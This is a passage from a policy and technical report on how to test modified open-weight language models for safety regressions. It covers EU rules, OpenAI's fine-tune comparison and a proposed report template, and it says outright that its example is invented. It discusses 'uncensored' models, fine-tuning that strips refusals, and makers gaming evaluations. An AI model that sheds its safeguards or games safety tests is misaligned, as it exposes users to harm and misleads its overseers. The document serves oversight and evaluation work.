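Merges are harder to classify. The European Commission includes the training of the parent models in its estimate of a merged model's cumulative compute, but its guidelines don't specify whether that compute also counts towards the modification. Many merges would exceed the threshold if the second parent's whole training counted, but hardly any would if only the merging itself did.

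The duties can also depend on who made the variant. If a developer quantizes its own model, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle under the guidelines, so the developer's duties still apply. A volunteer who makes an identical 4-bit copy falls below the threshold and has no duties under these rules.

Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold may not have to test for safety. The duties cover only the modification, and a provider who makes a free and open-source release does not have to keep technical documentation, which would otherwise include evaluation results. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

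Two other parts of the Act can apply however little compute a modifier uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, says that anyone whose change results in a high-risk AI system may become that system's provider. Turning a chat model into a tool that ranks job applicants could count as such a change, though the duties for such uses don't start until December 2027. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban extends to systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This comes close to a duty to keep one safeguard working, but it has little relevance to models that produce only text.

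### Safe reference models

Providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show that they have done so by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

The Chapter lets a provider skip some steps if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". This is the nearest thing in the EU's rules to comparing a variant with its parent. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A model may serve as the reference for a given risk if:

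- it was on the market before the Chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its provider found the risks acceptable and the AI Office has its report
- the provider making the comparison has enough information about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable

The Chapter treats the second condition as met for a provider's own models. For another developer's model, the provider needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading an open model's weights may therefore not be enough.

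The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about
- its scores on light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities, and of capabilities specific to that risk, are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error
- there are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one

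Providers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. They must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference, but the Chapter doesn't specify a number for this margin.

The provider of a model with this status doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and counts it among those that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

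A model could meet these conditions even if it had lost some of its refusals. Suppose a provider fine-tunes its own model for customer service, and the model starts answering virology questions that it used to refuse. Its biology scores would probably stay the same, as they did when Dombrowski and colleagues compared chat models with copies stripped of their safeguards, so it would pass the benchmark condition. The third condition mentions safeguards, but it covers only known differences or ones there is reason to suspect, and the light-weight benchmarks wouldn't reveal this one. A model that began helping with everyday fraud would be even less likely to fail, because the Chapter names only four risks that every provider has to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

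Other parts of the Chapter come closer to requiring a safety regression test. A full assessment must check how well safeguards hold up, including against deliberate fine-tuning. The provider's report must also describe the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ. Both duties fall on the developer of the parent model, who has to anticipate what other people's changes might do.

### What developers and platforms do

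OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares two fine-tuned models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with the open chat models they were made from, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The fine-tuned models label content according to a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI doesn't recommend them for chat, but tested them in chat settings because anyone who downloads them can use them that way. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, including the average over all 11 categories of OpenAI's harder test of disallowed content.

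| Test | 120b parent | 120b fine-tune | 20b parent | 20b fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, average | 88.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| – violent wrongdoing | 81.7 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| – self-harm intent | 95.0 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| – sexual content about minors | 96.7 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Jailbreaks, violence | 98.3 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Withholding a phrase the developer has banned | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |

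OpenAI concludes the fine-tunes generally perform on par with their parents on disallowed content, with minor degradations in some categories. But each fine-tune scored lower than its parent in nine of the 11 categories. If a fine-tune were no different from its parent, a result that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, so a small real loss seems likely. The report gives no number of prompts, no intervals and no margin, so readers can't judge any single category. It also doesn't test for over-refusal. OpenAI states outright that the fine-tunes tend to do worse when instructions conflict, and that the reason needs more research.

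OpenAI did not repeat its worst-case tests for biological and cyber misuse, reasoning that the earlier results carried over because the new training included no extra data on either subject. This argument is similar to the Code's approach. It is a reasonable way to rule out new knowledge but not weaker refusals, so the chat tests were still worth running.

Most makers of variants publish much less, and hosting platforms don't seem to insist on more. Many models on Hugging Face have no model card, and thousands are labelled "uncensored", so the site evidently doesn't require models to pass a safety test before they are uploaded.

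The main licences don't require a test either. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for these models and Alibaba for Qwen3, requires people who redistribute a modified version to mark the files they changed. Meta's licences for its Llama 3 models require a variant's name to begin with "Llama" and prohibit a list of harmful uses. A developer who added a testing condition might lose the EU's open-source exemption, since the European Commission expects qualifying licences to let people modify a model freely and pass it on with few conditions.

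Rules elsewhere also leave out most small developers who modify models. California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. China regulates services offered to its public rather than uploading weights. A Chinese technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, called for a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a sample it should answer. This covered over-refusal, but a variant's refusal rate on the first sample could fall from 99% to 95% and the variant could still pass. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in current regulation.

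### Who should bear the duty?

One argument against requiring small modifiers to test their variants is that the work would fall on people who are often unpaid. The European Commission says its high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many EU businesses don't develop general-purpose models. Research would also suffer if fewer people published variants. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that open weights spread power more widely and allow more open research, including independent safety research on DeepSeek's R1.

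Most of the cost would be human labour rather than computing. It would take about 4,000 hours to check the judge by hand, as Kaya did, for every uncensored repository that the account mradermacher hosted in 2025.

A duty to test might also fail to reach the people who do the most damage. Makers of uncensored models already know that their models comply with harmful requests, and could publish them anonymously or elsewhere. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A duty to test would mainly help when safeguards are lost by accident.

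But users are least likely to notice accidental losses. A school choosing between two 4-bit builds of the same model can't tell from their names, file sizes or quality scores whether either has stopped refusing requests that the parent model refuses. The parent model's developer can't tell the school either, because the developer has never seen the builds.

An open model is also hard to withdraw once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working. The Commission's power to order a recall is limited for the same reason. Open models also often pass between many parties in several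 countries, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm.

These arguments support tying the duty to how widely a variant is used rather than to the compute that went into it. On Hugging Face, some 45,000 repositories, a small share of the total, account for nearly all downloads. Volunteers whose models hardly anyone downloads would not have to test them. A platform could run the automated tests itself for roughly $110,000 at Kadadekar's prices for small models, though larger models would cost far more and checking the judge by hand would take over 100,000 hours. On the day a model is released, nobody knows how popular it will be, so some harm would occur before the test. Until then, the platform could label the variant as untested, so that the school would at least know nobody had checked it.

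## What should a safety report on a variant contain?

None of the common formats for documenting a model has a field for how far its safety has shifted from its parent's. The template proposed here combines parts of those formats with the tests described so far, and it has not been adopted as a standard.

### What existing formats cover

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short account of a model's purpose, evaluation and limits. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out that model cards have no dedicated place for safety evaluations and don't link each score to the prompts and metric behind it. Their own short form provides both. When they filled it in from published documents, the card for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had a single safety score, 80.6, with no metric, and the card for Qwen3-4B-Base had no safety results. Someone who fine-tuned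 the OLMo model and measured a refusal rate of 78% couldn't tell whether anything had got worse without knowing what the 80.6 measured.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built an online system that collects published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and flags what is missing from them. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature or the length limit. The system also flags scores for the same model that differ by more than 5% between organisations, but it doesn't account for sampling error or compare a variant with its parent.

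An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The idea comes from software, where SPDX and CycloneDX are widely used formats. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), software bills of materials leave out much that matters for AI, including the quality and origin of datasets and the chain of fine-tuning steps. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems. The list includes a hash of the model file, the model it came from, the training method and a hash of each dataset. Safety results would have to go under "security metrics", where the only example is robustness to manipulation.

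MLCommons publishes the most about measurement, including its judge's error rates. But Maple and colleagues exclude third-party repackages and duplicate quantized builds from the benchmark, so most variants will never get a grade. The grades are also too coarse to show a regression, because "Good" covers any unsafe rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference model. If the reference model's rate were 10%, a parent at 6% and its fine-tune at 14% would both be "Good".

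| Format | Identity | Test settings | Safety results | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Parent's name, optional | Free text | Free text | No field |
| EvalCards | Model name | Prompting method, metric | Score per benchmark | No field |
| Evaluation Cards | Model name, size, release date | Temperature, length limit | Score per benchmark and category | Judge's settings only |
| G7 list | File hash, ancestry, training, data | No field | "Security metrics" | No field |
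| MLCommons 1.0 | Model name, developer | Recorded for every run | Grade and Resilience Gap | Published |

Even when a field exists, it is often empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Only 9.8% had anything under safety risks, 16.7% under technical limitations and 39.4% under datasets. The tool may have missed some information, since it left "intended use" blank for every model. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 went beyond placeholder text.

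### The fields

| Field | What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hashes of the weights and chat template; the parent and its hash; method, data and tool version | Applying one build's result to another |
| Test conditions | Template, system prompt, sampling settings, length limit and software version, for both models | Blaming the weights for a change in the set-up |
| Prompts | Source, number, whether public or hidden, and the result of an overlap search | Taking memorised refusals for safety |
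| Attacks | Each attack, the model used to develop it, attempts per prompt and the rule for combining them | Comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-100 rate |
| Judge | Version, instructions, and errors that people found in its labels for this variant | Taking a new writing style for new harm |
| Results | Both rates, the paired shift with its interval, churn, the null variant's result, and a breakdown by harm category | Taking chance for a regression, or missing a loss in one category |
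| Over-refusal and capability | The same comparison on harmless requests, and a check that the model still answers properly | Approving a model that is broken or refuses everything |
| Margin and verdict | The margin, the date of choosing it, and what the result establishes | Choosing the standard after seeing the result |
| Not tested | Languages, attacks, harms and uses left out | Reading a gap as a pass |
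| Expiry | An end date and the changes that call for a retest | Relying on an outdated result |

The hashes matter because people copy documentation from one model to another. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, the 269 models with the most complete bills of materials were mostly well-known models and repackaged or quantized copies of them, whose makers probably reused the parent's model card. A safety report copied this way would describe a different file, and checking the hash would reveal the mismatch. A report on an adapter should give the hashes of both the adapter and its parent model.

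The report should give the judge's error rates on the variant's own replies, because rates measured elsewhere may not apply. MLCommons tested its judge on 859 replies labelled by people. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies in the benchmark, even if every reply had been safe. It flagged fewer than 19%, even when the models were under attack. The human-labelled replies must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark as a whole, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

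Results should include the number of labels that changed in each direction, because readers can't calculate a paired interval from the two rates alone. Publishing every label is better still. Kaya released the judge's labels and the human labels, numbered by prompt, but withheld the models' replies to harmful requests. This lets others recalculate the shift and the churn without receiving any dangerous text.

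Kaya also wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them and later listed every departure from the plan, including 100 pairs of replies that should have been labelled by hand and weren't. But the plan was in a private repository, so outsiders have to ask to see its dates. The maker of a variant could instead upload the plan to the model's public page before running the test, and the platform would record the date. Public plans are still rare. Reuel and colleagues' system has a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

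A report on a variant should list what was not tested as specifically as the MLCommons report does, because readers can't tell from a phrase like "limited testing" what was left out. That report states that the benchmark excludes conversations of more than one message, images, models that use tools, and changes to the weights.

A result should expire even if the weights stay the same, because attackers find new methods and test prompts leak. One year is a reasonable default, though no evidence supports that exact figure. The maker should retest sooner after any change to the weights, the number format, the template, the system prompt or the software that runs the model. A new attack that works on the parent is also a reason to retest.

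### A filled-in example

Suppose the dental software firm from earlier has fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight chat model on its appointment dialogues. Everything in this report is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | FrontDesk-8B, version 1.2, SHA-256 hash 3f9a…; parent Example-8B-Chat, hash c07e…; LoRA adapter merged into the weights; 10,000 appointment dialogues, three epochs; training tool version 4.1 |
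| Test conditions | Parent's template for both models, no system prompt, temperature 0, limit of 1,024 tokens, 16-bit weights, same software version |
| Prompts | 440 public harmful requests in English, ten in each of 44 categories; no shared eight-token sequences with the dialogues; overlap with the parent's training data unknown |
| Attacks | None; one attempt per request |
| Judge | Open-weight judge, version 2.0; people confirmed 28 of the 30 changes for the worse and 7 of the 8 for the better, and found no missed changes in 50 other pairs |
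| Results | Parent complied with 66 (15.0%), variant with 88 (20.0%); 30 labels changed for the worse and 8 for the better; shift +5.0 points, 95% interval 2.3 to 7.7; churn 8.6% |
| Null variant | 8-bit copy of the parent: shift +0.5 points, churn 5.0% |
| By category | Largest change in unqualified medical advice, from 1 of 10 to 6 of 10 |
| Over-refusal | 250 harmless requests: parent refused 20, variant 17; shift −1.2 points, 95% interval −3.8 to 1.4 |
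| Capability | Sensible answers to 98 of 100 everyday questions; parent 99 |
| Margin | 5 points for harmful compliance and for over-refusal, uploaded 3 November, eight days before the test |
| Verdict | Safety regression shown; non-inferiority not shown |
| Not tested | Jailbreaks, repeated attempts, other languages, longer conversations, the firm's own system prompt, quantized copies |
| Expiry | One year, or any change to the weights, template, system prompt or software |

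The verdict has two parts, both based on the interval. The fine-tune is less safe than its parent on these requests, because the whole interval lies above zero. If the two models were equally safe, a split as uneven as 30 to 8 would occur only about once in 2,100 tests. The firm hasn't shown that the loss is small enough to accept, because the upper end of the interval, 7.7, is above the margin of 5. It hasn't shown that the loss is too large either, because the lower end, 2.3, is below the margin.

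If the firm had reported only that compliance rose from 66 to 88, a reader would have had to treat the two rates as independent. The interval would then run from about 0 to 10 points, and the regression would no longer be clear. The change in medical advice should worry a dental firm most, but ten requests are too few to establish it. The firm should write more requests for medical advice and test them separately.

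Adding more general prompts to the test probably wouldn't make this fine-tune pass, because its estimated loss is the same size as the margin. Adding prompts until the result passes would also defeat the purpose of fixing the margin in advance. According to Han and Takahashi, an organisation with such a model has to choose whether to ship it, withhold it or patch it. The firm could retrain the model or test it with the system prompt that customers will get, and either would require a new report.

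The people who rely on a report may not know what a paired interval is. Reuel and colleagues' system opens with a plain-language summary and keeps the technical detail in a separate view, because the policy specialists they interviewed wanted a clear conclusion they could read quickly. The firm's report could begin: "This model helps with harmful requests more often than the model it was made from (20% of our test requests, up from 15%). We have not tested it against jailbreaks."

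### How much work for which variant

A hobbyist who uploads a quantized build needs a one-page form. It would list the hashes, the tool and format, any calibration data, the software, the shift on about 250 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and what was not tested. A script could fill in nearly all of this, but the hobbyist would still have to read the pairs of replies whose labels changed. At 10% churn, that means about 25 harmful requests and half an hour's work.

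The main obstacle to a comparison may be running the parent, since people often quantize a model because the original doesn't fit on their computer. The parent's developer or a platform could help by publishing the parent's labels on a standard set of prompts for each of the common programs that run models. An 8-bit copy is a fair substitute if it fits, but the form should state which baseline the hobbyist used. Someone who can't make any comparison can still give the hashes and write "safety not tested", which is more than most model pages offer now.

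The maker of a fine-tune or merge should write a report like the dental firm's if they expect other people to use the model. Training on new data can change a model's writing style as well as its refusals, so the human check on the judge matters more than for a quantized build. A report on a merge should compare its results with each parent's, or at least with the safest parent's.

Variants with many users should have the fullest report, as should those whose failures would do serious harm even with few users, such as a tutor for schoolchildren. This report would add several replies per prompt, hidden prompts, attacks developed separately on each model, tests with both the parent's and the maker's settings, a comparison with the original chat model, and separate prompts and a margin for each severe harm. Somebody outside the maker's organisation should run at least part of the test.

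Erfan and colleagues found nearly 100,000 models with more than 100 downloads, so even a one-page form for each would have to be filled in mostly automatically.

### Objections

Computing costs are small for models of this size, although cost is the most obvious objection. Generating and judging the roughly 2,000 replies in the dental firm's test would cost a little over $2 at the prices Kadadekar paid for small models. Reading 88 pairs of replies at a minute per pair takes about an hour and a half. Writing new prompts and testing for severe harms cost far more, so only the fullest report includes them. Dhar and colleagues similarly argue that reports should be easy to write and shouldn't require evaluations that need excessive computing.

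Gaming is harder to prevent. A maker could train the variant on the public prompts, test ten versions and report the best, or make up the numbers. Hashes and published labels make invented results risky, because anyone can download the same file and rerun the test. Hidden prompts make it harder to train on the test. MLCommons also keeps its judge's instructions and component models private, so that developers can't tune a model to score well with that judge. These measures don't stop a maker from publishing a report only when the variant passes. Labeling every variant without a report "untested" would at least put makers who withhold reports at a disadvantage.

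A completed form may also give false assurance. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example in which a reply counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A tester could apply that rule perfectly and learn nothing about safety. Similarly, a report with every field filled in could rest on prompts that have little to do with how people use the model. The template can't prevent this, but readers can at least see which prompts and judge the tester chose. Avoiding badges and single grades also helps, because "non-inferior to its parent on 440 direct requests in English" is harder to misread than "safe".

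The last objection is that reports would advertise the least safe models. They would reveal little about deliberately uncensored models, since thousands already have "uncensored" in their names or descriptions. But where safety was lost by accident, a report could reveal that a popular quantized build answers questions about weapons that its parent model refuses, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

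When deciding how much to publish about such weaknesses, MLCommons considers whether a disclosure merely documents a weakness or makes it much easier to exploit. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models it tests. For child sexual exploitation, experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can attach margins of error.

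Makers of variants could follow a similar rule, publishing the overall result and most categories but sharing results on the most severe harms only with the platform and trusted reviewers. The public report should then state that those results exist and who holds them, or readers might assume that the maker never ran the test. Withholding the results protects the public only while few people know about the weakness, and it leaves ordinary users less informed, so a maker who finds a severe regression should normally also withdraw the variant.

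### Who could run or check the tests

The maker of a variant knows its training data and tools, so they should write the first draft of the report. But makers tend to omit details. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which both a model's developer and an outside party reported results on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

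A second tester is valuable because results often differ between testers. In Reuel and colleagues' data, only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party. Of the 181 groups of scores from several organisations, 94 had a gap above the 5% threshold. Some of those gaps will come from different settings rather than mistakes, which is another reason to publish the settings.

Platforms could run the automated part, university groups and safety institutes could take on the high-stakes variants, and a business that buys a fine-tune could make a report a condition of the contract. A checker can do useful checks without repeating everything. Recalculating the interval from the published labels takes minutes, and rerunning 50 randomly chosen prompts would reveal a wrong template or a swapped file.

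The report's writer also needs to accept corrections. Dhar and colleagues propose a form for challenging claims, a named team to respond and published deadlines. For a hobbyist, the model's discussion page would be enough. MLCommons gives developers 14 days' notice before publishing results about their models, and a tester who finds a regression in someone else's variant could do the same. The variant's maker could use that time to check whether the tester ran the right file with the right template.
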